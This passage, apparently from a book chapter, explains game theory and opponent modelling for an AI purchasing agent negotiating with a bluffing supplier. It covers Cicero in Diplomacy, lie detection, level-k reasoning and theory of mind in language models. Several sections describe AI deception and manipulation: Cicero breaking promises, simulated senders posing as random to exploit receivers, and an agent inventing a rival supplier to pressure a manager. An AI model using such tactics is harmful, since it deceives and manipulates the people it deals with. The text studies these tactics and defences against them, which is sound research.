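The sample-size calculation assumes that the manager's bluff rate stays the same for all 65 cases. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sorted the ways in which programs deal with opponents who change into five groups, from the crudest to the most sophisticated:

- ignoring the change;
- forgetting old evidence;
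- preparing responses to particular kinds of opponent in advance;
- learning a model of the opponent;
- theory of mind, which here means modelling how the opponent reasons about the program.

The agent can easily add forgetting to its count of bluffs, for example by reducing the weight of every old case by 20% each time a new one arrives. But the total weight of its evidence would then never exceed that of five cases, however long it dealt with her. An agent that forgets fast enough to follow a changing person can't also collect the 50 or more cases it needs to measure her precisely.

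Changes in a person's signalling habits are hardest to handle when the AI system itself causes them. Çelikok and colleagues distinguish programs that treat a user's behaviour as fixed from those that treat her as someone who plans around what the program will do. They compared the two approaches with ten people, who helped a program guess a secret word by answering yes-or-no questions. The program did better when it assumed that people chose their answers with its next question in mind, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

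Those ten people wanted the program to understand them, but a bluffing manager doesn't want the agent to understand her. If she works out that the agent keeps a record of her threats, she can carry out two small ones to build credibility and then bluff about a large one. The students who bargained over coloured chips also adjusted to their computer opponents within a few games.

### Diplomacy, a game of broken promises

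The board game Diplomacy has been the main test of AI systems against people who negotiate freely and break their word. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War, and the first to hold 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. Each turn, players send each other private messages and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Nothing binds them to their promises, so the messages are cheap talk. Alliances benefit both sides until one breaks them.

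In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program and played Diplomacy against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

#### Planning around human habits

A program that learns only by playing itself can arrive at strategies that no person would expect, which is a handicap in a game that requires allies. Cicero's planning therefore used human games as an anchor. In the method, called piKL, a program first learns by imitation how likely people are to make each move. It then looks for moves that maximise:

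expected score − λ × distance from human play

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A large λ keeps the program close to human habits, and at λ = 0 those habits have no effect.

Suppose people in a certain position keep a promise 80% of the time, and breaking it would gain them one extra point. If the other players' moves are held fixed, the formula gives a 22% chance of breaking the promise when λ is 10, 40% when λ is 1, and 97% when λ is 0.2. The same calculation can also forecast the behaviour of another player who has human habits but notices good opportunities.

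*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested such forecasts on 226 human games. With a fairly strong pull towards human play, the program predicted people's moves as well as pure imitation did, and it played significantly better. All the planning programs predicted strong players better than weak ones. The games had no messages, so the test did not cover people's promises.

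#### How people and Cicero lied to each other

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later examined how much of Cicero's success came from communication. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other places. The human players knew that some of their opponents were AI. They marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

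Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its communication apparently contributed little. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another, the most useful form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres to a player's total, whereas playing France instead of Russia, a middling country to play, added 2.8.

People lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked about 5% of their messages to it as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). They also suspected Cicero more, flagging 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of those from people. This suspicion seems to have been misplaced, because a program that compared promises with moves found that Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.8% of its messages, while people broke commitments to Cicero in 1.2% of theirs. The comparison is rough, since about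 half of the violations the program reported were false alarms.

The players caught only five of the 45 lies they told one another. They also flagged 157 human messages that the senders had not marked as lies.

An earlier study, *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), found that lies in Diplomacy are hard to recognise. It used 17,289 messages from games between people, each labelled by its sender and its receiver. About 5% were lies. A computer model that used the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as the players themselves. This reflects the players' difficulty in spotting lies more than the model's skill, since the model caught only 17% of the lies in a later test.

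#### Detecting lies from what they would gain

That later test was part of an attempt to detect lies by calculating who would profit from them. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a program called CTRL-D, which translates a message into the moves it proposes. The program then uses Cicero's estimates of how good each position is to calculate three numbers. If Austria asks Italy for help and promises a move in return, the numbers are:

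- Bait: how much Italy gains by following the proposal instead of its own plan, if Austria keeps its promise.
- Switch: how much worse off Italy is if it follows the proposal and Austria betrays it than if Austria keeps its promise.
- Edge: how much more Austria gains from a betrayal if Italy has followed the proposal than if Italy has stuck to its own plan.

Suppose Italy's position would be worth 6 if both sides followed the proposal, 5 if Italy stuck to its own plan and Austria kept its promise, and 3 if Italy followed the proposal and Austria betrayed it. The bait is 1 and the switch is 3. If a betrayal leaves Austria with 7 when Italy has followed the proposal and 5 when Italy has not, the edge is 2. A neural network uses these three numbers and the wording of the message to decide whether the message is a lie.

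Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which were lies. It flagged 20 messages, 19 of them lies, but missed the other 61 lies. A message it didn't flag therefore still had a 6% chance of being a lie, compared with 8% for messages in general. Most of the lies it missed contained no specific proposal that it could evaluate. In a second set of games, between people and Cicero, human reviewers judged 73% of the messages it flagged to be deceptive.

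For comparison, a small version of the language model Llama 3.1 judged the same 1,000 messages. It caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all the messages, and more than 90% of those it flagged were not lies. Llama 3.1 is now old, and a current model might do much better.

CTRL-D doesn't learn anything about individual senders. It would give two players in the same position the same score for the same words, even if one of them had never broken a promise. This is a weakness, but it also means the program needs no record of past bluffs. The purchasing agent could similarly calculate what a bluff would be worth to the manager this week, then combine the result with her estimated bluff rate.

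### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

An agent built on a language model starts with assumptions about people from its training, and these matter most when it has little record of the person's behaviour. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared models' predictions with what people chose in 9,831 pairs of gambles. A typical choice was between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10.

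A perfectly rational gambler, in the simplest sense, picks whichever gamble pays more on average. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with people's real choices. When it answered without reasoning, its predictions didn't closely match either the rule or people's choices. GPT-4o also predicted what monkeys would choose, and its predictions of monkeys' choices were closer to people's real choices than its predictions of people's choices were.

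In a second experiment, the models saw 47 choices that somebody had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, and both were close to what a rational model of choice implies. People evidently also assume that others are rational when interpreting their behaviour. Passing the manager's threat to a human buyer might therefore not correct the agent's mistake, because the buyer may find the overly rational explanation convincing.

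Liu and colleagues ran these tests on models from 2024. Newer studies mostly measure something slightly different:

- In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the predictions of leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, varied only 53% to 70% as much as people's real answers. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93% but was much worse at predicting individuals.
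- *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that larger and newer models were not consistently better at simulating people, and that extended reasoning in GPT-5 brought no improvement. It suggests overly rational answers as a possible cause.
- *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compared models with people choosing between jobs. People moved gradually towards the better-paid job as the pay gap grew, and specialised decision models reproduced this better than language models did. Almost none of the models reproduced the share of people who weren't paying attention.

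Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied the models' own decisions instead of their predictions about people. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A rational model could still predict irrational people correctly, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well models predict people.

Language models can also infer a personal preference where there is none. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two imaginary currencies of equal value, and said that people preferred 12 units of the first to 11 of the second. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this isn't evidence of which currency people like. Both models nevertheless began to favour the first currency in their own choices. An agent with the same weakness might conclude that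 the manager is aggressive because she threatened in a year when costs had forced every supplier to threaten.

No study cited here repeats the gambling test on the newest models, so it is unclear how much they still overrate human rationality. The evidence that they understate how much people differ is more recent and more direct.

Either error would make an agent misread habitual bluffers. An agent that expects every unresolved manager to bluff at the equilibrium rate of about 44% is indifferent between yielding and standing firm. But if the manager threatens every spring out of habit, yielding costs the agent $10,000 more per threat than standing firm.

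Costly signals would mislead such an agent differently. It would treat a week of withheld deliveries as near proof that the manager is resolved, because a calculating bluffer would lose money by withholding them. But if the manager is angry and her β is 0.5, the chance that she is resolved is only 52%, and the agent would pay $30,000 to satisfy a threat it should have defied.

However, real models don't always expect calculated bluffs. In Liar's Poker, GPT-4.1 and o3 mostly treated their opponent's bids as honest. A retailer would have to test its own agent on real suppliers' messages to find out which mistake the agent makes.

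### From reading people to steering them

An agent that can predict how the manager responds to each message can also choose the message that makes her do what it wants. If it learns that she gives in whenever a customer mentions a rival supplier, it can mention a supplier that doesn't exist.

Experimental evidence suggests that a model of human habits can serve this purpose. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple tasks. They then trained a second program to influence the network, and tested that program on new people. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the program decided when each option would pay. It had to give both options the same number of rewards, yet it steered people to its target option in about 70% of their choices. In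 another task, people entrusted money to the program, which was able to raise its own earnings or make the two sides' earnings more equal, depending on the aim the researchers set.

Tools for detecting lies carry a similar risk. A deceiver could use the bait, switch and edge calculations to find the promise that is most tempting to believe and most profitable to break. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that work like theirs may help future systems hide deception.

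Influencing people in free conversation is harder than controlling when a button gives a reward. In the 24 games of Diplomacy with Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player made a suggested move they had not already planned. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade each other. This is weak evidence about how well current language models could persuade someone who doesn't know they are dealing with a machine, because Cicero dates from 2022 and its players knew they were facing one.

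## Reasoning about the other side's reasoning

Once the sales manager adjusts her bluffing to how the purchasing agent reads threats, the agent can try to anticipate this, and she can anticipate that too. In the biscuit dispute, the best advice to each side reverses each time that side reconsiders.

Suppose the manager starts out threatening only when she is resolved:

| Step | Player | What the player expects | Best response |
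|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manager | Nothing in particular; she is honest by habit | Threaten only when resolved |
| 1 | Agent | Threats are honest | Yield to threats |
| 2 | Manager | The agent yields to threats | Threaten every time |
| 3 | Agent | Everyone threatens, so only 40% of threats are real | Stand firm |
| 4 | Manager | The agent stands firm, so a bluff only damages her standing | Threaten only when resolved |
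| 5 | Agent | Threats are honest | Yield to threats |

At step 4 the manager is honest again, but now as a calculated choice, and step 5 repeats step 1. The agent yields at steps 1, 5 and 9 and stands firm at steps 3, 7 and 11. No step is a natural place to stop, because if the agent knew why the manager would stop at step 4, it would have a reason to go on to step 5, and if she knew that, she would go on to step 6.

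An agent that stops reasoning at the wrong step loses money, whether it wrongly yields or wrongly stands firm. Yielding to a manager who threatens every time costs an average of $10,000 more per threat than standing firm. Standing firm against an honest manager costs $20,000 more than yielding.

### How many steps people take

Economists have often measured depth of reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. Players who ignore the others might pick at random, and their guesses would average about 50. A player who expects this picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. A player who expects everyone to pick 33 picks 22, and further steps lead to 15, 10 and eventually zero. Zero is the equilibrium, because if everyone picks it, nobody gains by picking anything else.

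Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Their first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. The target was two thirds of the average, a little under 25, so a player who took two steps and guessed 22 came close to winning, while one who reasoned to zero would have lost. The best number of steps depends on the group. When Richard Thaler ran the game for readers of the *Financial Times* in 1997, the average was about 19 and the winning guess was 13, which is between three and four steps.

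Level-k models grew out of this work and *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995) by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson. They turn the steps into a theory in which a level-0 player doesn't reason about others, and a player at any higher level gives the best response to the level just below. Stahl and Wilson had students play twelve small games and looked for the rule that best fitted each student's choices. The largest group, whom they called "worldly", expected a mixture of simple players and players who followed the equilibrium, rather than opponents who were all at one level.

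Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong built a model around such mixtures in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004). Each player assumes that everyone else is at some lower level, but has the right idea of how common those lower levels are relative to one another. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

share of people at level k = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

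The parameter τ is the average level, and a value of about 1.5 fitted many of the games that Camerer and colleagues examined. The table shows what each level would guess in a large group if τ is 1.5.

| Level | Share of people | Guess in a level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
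| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

For example, a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy knows that levels 0 and 1 occur in the ratio 22 to 33, so she expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. Their average guess would be 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and two thirds of that is 26.7. Deeper players' guesses never get close to zero, because these players allow for the shallow ones. The average over everyone is about 33.5, so the winning guess is about 22.

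In the biscuit dispute, the agent can use the same approach to ask what proportion of managers bluff, instead of following the endless series of steps. Suppose it thinks that 30% of managers have reached the bluffing step and the rest are honest, for whatever reason. The average bluff rate is then 30%, so 69% of threats are real and the agent should yield. If 60% of managers have reached that step, only 53% of threats are real and it should stand firm. The agent can estimate this proportion from experience with many suppliers rather than deduce it.

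Both models depend heavily on what a level-0 player does, which the researcher has to assume. If a manager's instinct were to threaten every spring, and honesty took calculation, a level-1 agent would stand firm instead of yielding. A person's level can also change from one kind of game to another. When Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber (2015) tested the same people on two families of games, a person's level in one family did little to predict their level in the other. The agent therefore can't measure the manager's level in one kind of dispute and rely on it in another.

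### Working out the opponent's depth during play

A program can instead estimate an opponent's depth as it plays. In *The Social Bayesian Brain* (2014), Marie Devaine, Guillaume Hollard and Jean Daunizeau described a family of such programs, called k-ToM. A k-ToM program has a model of an opponent at every depth below its own. After each move, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each depth, based on how well that depth's model predicted the move. It then plays the best response to the models' combined prediction.

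Suppose an agent is equally likely to be reasoning at any of three depths. Each depth leads to a different move 80% of the time and to each of the other two moves 10% of the time. One move raises the probability of the depth it fits from 33% to 80%, and a second move of the same kind raises it to 97%. Learning is this fast only when different depths lead to different moves. In the biscuit dispute, an agent at step 1 and an agent at step 5 both yield, so the manager can't tell them apart by their actions.

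Devaine and colleagues had people play repeated games against these programs. They told participants either that their opponent was another person or that they were gambling, as in a casino. Against the programs that modelled their opponents, people won when they believed they were facing a person and lost when they believed they were gambling. A manager may likewise reason less deeply about a purchasing agent if she thinks of it as a machine that follows rules.

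CHASE, a more recent model by Niklas Buergi, Christian Ruff and colleagues at the University of Zurich, builds on the cognitive hierarchy to describe how people update their beliefs about an opponent's level of reasoning from round to round in games like rock-paper-scissors. It can therefore represent a person who reasons more deeply against one opponent than against another.

### Beliefs that contain other people's beliefs

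Unlike a guessing game, a supply dispute can last for weeks, and its outcome may depend on facts the agent can't see, such as whether the manager has another buyer. Computer scientists often model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities after every observation and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff over time.

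A standard POMDP treats other people as random noise in the environment, so the program can't learn anything about them from repeated dealings. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi removed this limitation by introducing interactive POMDPs in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). In an interactive POMDP, every possibility the program considers combines a state of the world with a model of the other party. The model can be as simple as a fixed bluff rate, or it can describe a reasoning person with her own aims, sources of information and beliefs, including beliefs about the program.

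Suppose the purchasing agent has two models of the manager. In the first, she expects the agent to yield, so she bluffs whenever she is unresolved. In the second, she expects it to stand firm, so she never bluffs. Before the manager makes a threat, the agent considers the two models equally likely and puts the chance that she is resolved at 40%.

| Possibility | Before the threat | After the threat |
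|---|---|---|
| Resolved, expects the agent to yield | 20% | 29% |
| Resolved, expects the agent to stand firm | 20% | 29% |
| Unresolved, expects the agent to yield | 30% | 43% |
| Unresolved, expects the agent to stand firm | 30% | 0% |

The threat rules out the last possibility, and the other three become proportionally more likely. The chance that she is resolved rises to 57%. The agent also learns about her view of it, since the chance that she expects it to yield rises from 50% to 71%.

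If the agent stands firm now, she will revise her beliefs about it, so the agent has to update those beliefs inside its models of her. Suppose that in the first model she was 80% sure the agent was soft, meaning it yields 90% of the time, and otherwise thought it was hard, meaning it yields 20% of the time. She therefore put the chance that it would yield at 76%. After seeing it stand firm, she would think it only 33% likely to be soft and put the chance that it yields next time at 43%. The agent can predict this change before it acts, so it may stand firm even against a threat that is probably real, to discourage later bluffs.

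Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither party can see the other's beliefs or alter them directly. The agent can influence the manager only through what she observes.

#### Why depth is expensive

A person's model of an agent can include the agent's model of her, and this nesting could continue forever. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore set a maximum depth, at which the innermost party treats everyone else as noise. The program solves that innermost problem first and works outwards. If it considers M models at each of l levels, it must solve on the order of M^l ordinary partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). With ten models per level, that is about ten problems for one level and a thousand for three. Even one realistic POMDP can be very hard to solve.

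This is difficult partly because the program can't separate inference from planning; each requires the other, as *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) explains. To infer what the manager believes from what she did, the program has to work out what she would have planned under each possible belief. To plan its own reply, it has to simulate how the reply would change her beliefs. It has to do both at every level of nested reasoning.

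Methods that need less computation use a simpler model of the other party. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the program assumes that the other side can see the whole situation, so the computation needed to predict its intentions grows only in proportion to the depth of reasoning. This works well when both sides have good information. The assumption would fit poorly if the other side were a sales manager guessing at the retailer's stock levels.

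Another way to save effort is to stop the recursion at a shallow depth. In the word-guessing experiment by Çelikok and colleagues, the more successful program nested only one model inside another. The researchers describe the amount of computation that full interactive POMDPs require as a large challenge.

### Equilibrium as a stopping place

An equilibrium ends the regress because one more step of reasoning leads back to the same strategies. In the biscuit dispute, this happens when the bluff rate is about 44%.

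People would need to know a lot about each other to arrive there by reasoning alone. In the guessing game, which is the easier case, no guess above 67 makes sense because the average can't be more than 100. If everyone knows that everyone has seen this, no guess above 44 makes sense, then none above 30, and so on down to zero, which is the equilibrium. Players will reach it if they have what game theorists call common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

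In the biscuit dispute, common knowledge of rationality rules nothing out. Bluffing, honesty, yielding and standing firm are each the best response to something a rational opponent might do, which is why the steps went in a circle. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what else is needed for the players' expectations to form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that both are rational and that each knows the payoffs, that the other is rational, and what the other expects them to do. The conditions for three or more players are stricter.

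The last requirement is the hardest to meet. The manager would have to know how often the agent expects her to bluff, and the agent would have to know how often she expects it to yield. A manager who has never seen the agent's program has no obvious way to find out. Experience can partly replace this knowledge. In Nagel's experiment, the guesses moved towards zero when the students played several rounds and saw the results, though they did not reach it.

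Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi had two further objections to using equilibrium as a guide to action: a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and an equilibrium doesn't tell a player what to do if the opponent isn't following it. The safety that equilibrium play offers in two-player poker doesn't extend to the biscuit dispute, where both companies lose if the agent defies a manager who means what she says.

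### Why one step ahead is enough

Without an equilibrium to rely on, the agent has to decide how deeply to reason. More is not always better, as rock-paper-scissors shows. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) used the game in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* to compare orders of theory of mind. Suppose both players have mostly played paper so far:

- A zero-order player expects more paper and plays scissors.
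- A first-order player expects the opponent to reason like that and play scissors, so it plays rock.
- A second-order player expects rock and plays paper.
- A third-order player expects paper and plays scissors, the same move as the zero-order player.

(The numbering differs from that of level-k models. A zero-order player already responds to a prediction, so it corresponds to level 1.)

| Player | Against zero-order | Against first-order | Against second-order |
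|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Draws | Loses | Wins |
| First-order | Wins | Draws | Loses |
| Second-order | Loses | Wins | Draws |
| Third-order | Draws | Loses | Wins |

In this position, a player beats any opponent whose theory of mind is exactly one order lower. But a second-order player loses to a zero-order one because it mistakenly assumes its opponent has a plan.

De Weerd and colleagues gave their simulated agents a way to avoid this mistake. A second-order agent makes three predictions, one for each order of reasoning from zero to two, and gives more weight to the orders whose predictions have been right. If its opponent is simple, it can play as a zero-order or first-order agent would, so its ability to reason more deeply does no harm.

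They tested such agents against one another in four games. Three were rock-paper-scissors and two five-move versions of it. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which players have five tokens worth 1 to 5, use each token once, and win a round by playing the higher one. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, but third-order theory of mind added little. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same researchers, again reports diminishing returns above second order, this time in simulated trading. Second-order agents traded better than first-order ones because they considered the competing offers others might make.

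A program doesn't need many levels of recursive reasoning to do well against a variety of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, random play guarantees an average result of zero, but it can't exploit any opponent, and it finished only in the middle of the field in programming competitions. De Weerd and colleagues report that the champion of the first international competition, in 2000, looked for patterns in its opponents' moves and allowed for the possibility that they were doing the same to it.

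All these opponents were programs, but people also seem to stop after a few steps. If most managers take one or two, the purchasing agent needs to be able to take two or three. It could lose money by going further. For example, an agent that moves from step 3 to step 5 of the biscuit dispute starts yielding again to managers who threaten every time.

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into two tasks. The first is to decide whether to use theory of mind and how deeply to reason, and the second is to draw the right conclusion at that depth. A test that sets the depth of reasoning for a language model measures only the second task, so a model that scores well might still misjudge how deeply to reason about a particular opponent.

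### When the other side reasons more deeply

An agent can lower its depth of reasoning to suit a simpler opponent, but it can't raise it beyond its own limit. A first-order agent models only zero-order opponents. To model every possible opponent, an agent would need a complete model of an opponent who is modelling it, and that model would have to include a complete model of the agent itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever finish.

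A shallow agent therefore explains a deeper opponent's behaviour as that of some simpler opponent, and the deeper agent can choose which simpler opponent to imitate. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, using simulated agents that played a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. The receiver either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing.

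The receiver is a zero-order agent and knows two kinds of sender, neither of which models the receiver. One kind raises its offer after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance, as long as it keeps a minimum share for itself. The receiver does well against this kind by rejecting low offers until they improve. The other kind makes random offers, so the receiver should accept whatever it gets, because rejecting one offer can't improve the next.

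A first-order sender takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly high offer. The first kind of sender would be very unlikely to make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that it faces a random sender. The first-order sender then lowers its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other. On average, the first-order sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the minimum share that sender wanted.

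#### Noticing that no model fits

Alon and colleagues then gave the receiver a way to notice that something is wrong without having to understand it. They call the result ℵ-IPOMDP, where the Hebrew letter ℵ (aleph) stands for opponents that an agent has no model of. The receiver runs two checks on every kind of sender it knows.

The first check compares the sender's moves with those the receiver would expect. The program simulates many games with that kind of sender and compresses each sequence of offers with gzip, a file-compression tool. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a supposedly random sender who repeatedly makes the same low offer stands out. For opponents whose moves don't depend on earlier rounds, the program can instead compare how often each move occurs. The second check compares the receiver's total earnings with its earnings in the simulated games.

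Once a kind of sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When the receiver has ruled out every kind, the sender must be outside its models, so it switches to a defensive policy that doesn't rely on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every later offer. This hurts the receiver too, but the deeper sender can simulate the receiver, including the checks, and work out in advance how much it would lose by being greedy. The policy is therefore a commitment of the kind Schelling described, and one that the sender can verify.

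With the checks in place, the first-order senders still posed as random senders, but they had to vary their offers and pay enough to avoid suspicion. In the settings Alon and colleagues illustrate, the sender's total earnings relative to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Senders sometimes still deceived too aggressively and triggered the defence, which ended trade.

Stricter checks were not always better. With some settings, the receiver rejected offers even from senders that really were random, and it earned very little. A deceiver that wanted to keep at least half of the money often preferred no deal, because any offer that passed the checks would have left it worse off. No single setting was best against every kind of sender.

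#### Turning a bluff back on the bluffer

A second game shows a deceiver facing an opponent who reasons more deeply. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which applies for all 12 rounds. In each round, one player picks a row while the other picks a column, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown, or receives it if the amount is negative. The row player may know which table is in use, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees any payments until the end.

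| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A row player who doesn't think about the opponent picks top in game 1 and bottom in game 2. A zero-order column player can therefore tell from the row player's choices which game it is, and picks the column that carries no penalty.

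A first-order row player in game 1 opens with the bottom row instead. The column player concludes that this is game 2, picks left and loses 4. But a second-order column player recognises this as a bluff in game 1 and picks right, so the row player loses 2. The row player has no model of an opponent who understands the bluff, so it attributes the surprising choices to random error and keeps losing.

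When Alon and colleagues gave the first-order row player the aleph mechanism, it detected that the column player's moves didn't fit a zero-order opponent. It then switched to its defensive policy, which in this game is to pick the row with the best worst case. In game 1 that is the top row, which an honest player would also pick, so the row player stopped bluffing without ever finding out how its opponent had beaten it. The second-order column player then did best by picking the middle column, and neither side won anything from the other.

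These results come only from programs playing programs, and the deceivers in the tests knew as much as possible about the checks. A real opponent who didn't know about the checks would not be deterred, although the checks might still catch the deception. The mechanism also can't distinguish deception from other surprises, so it could go off because the agent's models are slightly wrong or because a partner is more generous than expected.

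The purchasing agent could run similar checks on its suppliers. If it has models only of honest managers and habitual bluffers, a manager who carries out small threats to make a large bluff believable will eventually fit neither. The mismatch may still be a false alarm, so refusing all further business would be drastic. Passing the dispute to a human buyer would do much less harm, though it would probably also deter the manager less.

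### Suspecting people who aren't plotting

Agents can also reason too deeply about someone who has no plan. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example. Someone waves to a friend in the street, and the friend doesn't wave back. The simplest explanation is that the friend didn't see them. A more elaborate one is that the friend saw them and chose to ignore them. With still deeper reasoning, they might suspect that the friend followed them there to upset them by pretending not to see them.

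In these models, the error arises because a second-order agent expects a first-order opponent, so it interprets everything the other party does as an attempt to influence it. If the other party is simpler than that, the agent sees a strategy where there is none. Alon and colleagues simulated such pairs in the same ultimatum game. When the two depths of reasoning matched well, the deeper receivers were sensibly sceptical of senders who were deceiving them. When the receiver reasoned too deeply for its partner, it came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick it, and it earned less as a result. *Between Prudence and Paranoia* (2023), an earlier version of the work, describes these agents as losing trust as well as reward.

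This happened only when the deeper agents believed the actions they saw were intentional. Alon and colleagues suggest that paranoia in people may involve the same overuse of strategic thinking, rather than a lack of theory of mind. The simulations show that this could happen, but they involved no patients. The idea fits Jervis's claim that governments tend to see a plan behind a rival's accidents and routines.

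A missing model can make honest behaviour look sinister even to an agent that applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose the purchasing agent has defied three small threats from the manager, and she carried out all of them. It considers three kinds of manager:

| Kind of manager | Probability at first | After three threats carried out | The same, if the agent has no honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: carries out every threat | 60% | 81% | – |
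| Patient deceiver: carries out small threats, bluffs about large ones | 10% | 14% | 73% |
| Careless bluffer: carries out half of her threats | 30% | 5% | 27% |

Without a model of an honest counterpart, the agent starts by giving the patient deceiver a 25% chance. Each threat she carries out counts as evidence that she is preparing a large bluff, and nothing she could do at this stage would look innocent. When she threatens to stop all deliveries, the agent puts the chance that she means it at only 14%. It refuses to yield, and if she is honest, it loses $20,000 more than it would have by yielding.

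The remedy resembles the cognitive hierarchy, in which each player allows for opponents at every lower level. Alon, Barnby and colleagues propose the same extension for the aleph mechanism, which otherwise treats an opponent who is simpler than expected as an anomaly. With this extension, the purchasing agent would keep its honest model, estimate an 84% chance that the large threat is real, and yield. It would also yield to a manager who was a patient deceiver, because her record up to that point would be the same.

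## How many levels language models manage

A purchasing agent built on a language model would have to work out what the sales manager believes about it and then choose a reply to her threats that fits. Researchers test the first ability with questions about stories and the second with games. A model can do well at one and badly at the other. Most of the game experiments used models that their makers have since replaced.

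### Answering questions about nested beliefs

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), by Winnie Street and colleagues, tested people and models on short stories followed by true-or-false statements about what one character thought another believed or wanted. The best models did about as well as adults.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests overstate the depth of reasoning they require. Suppose the question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and saw one another watching, the answer is where the cake went, and a model can give it without working through the four layers of belief.

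By their standard, a question counts as fourth-order only if each of its four layers depends on a different event. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an earlier test, met that standard. In the test by Street and colleagues, no statement depended on more than three events. Of the 21 true statements with three or more layers, 10 repeated a nested belief that the story had stated explicitly.

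You et al. then wrote stories in which every layer depends on its own event. In September 2026 they asked four models the questions. The models had to answer in their own words, without extended thinking (reasoning at length before answering). Twenty people answered questions on three of the stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
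|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

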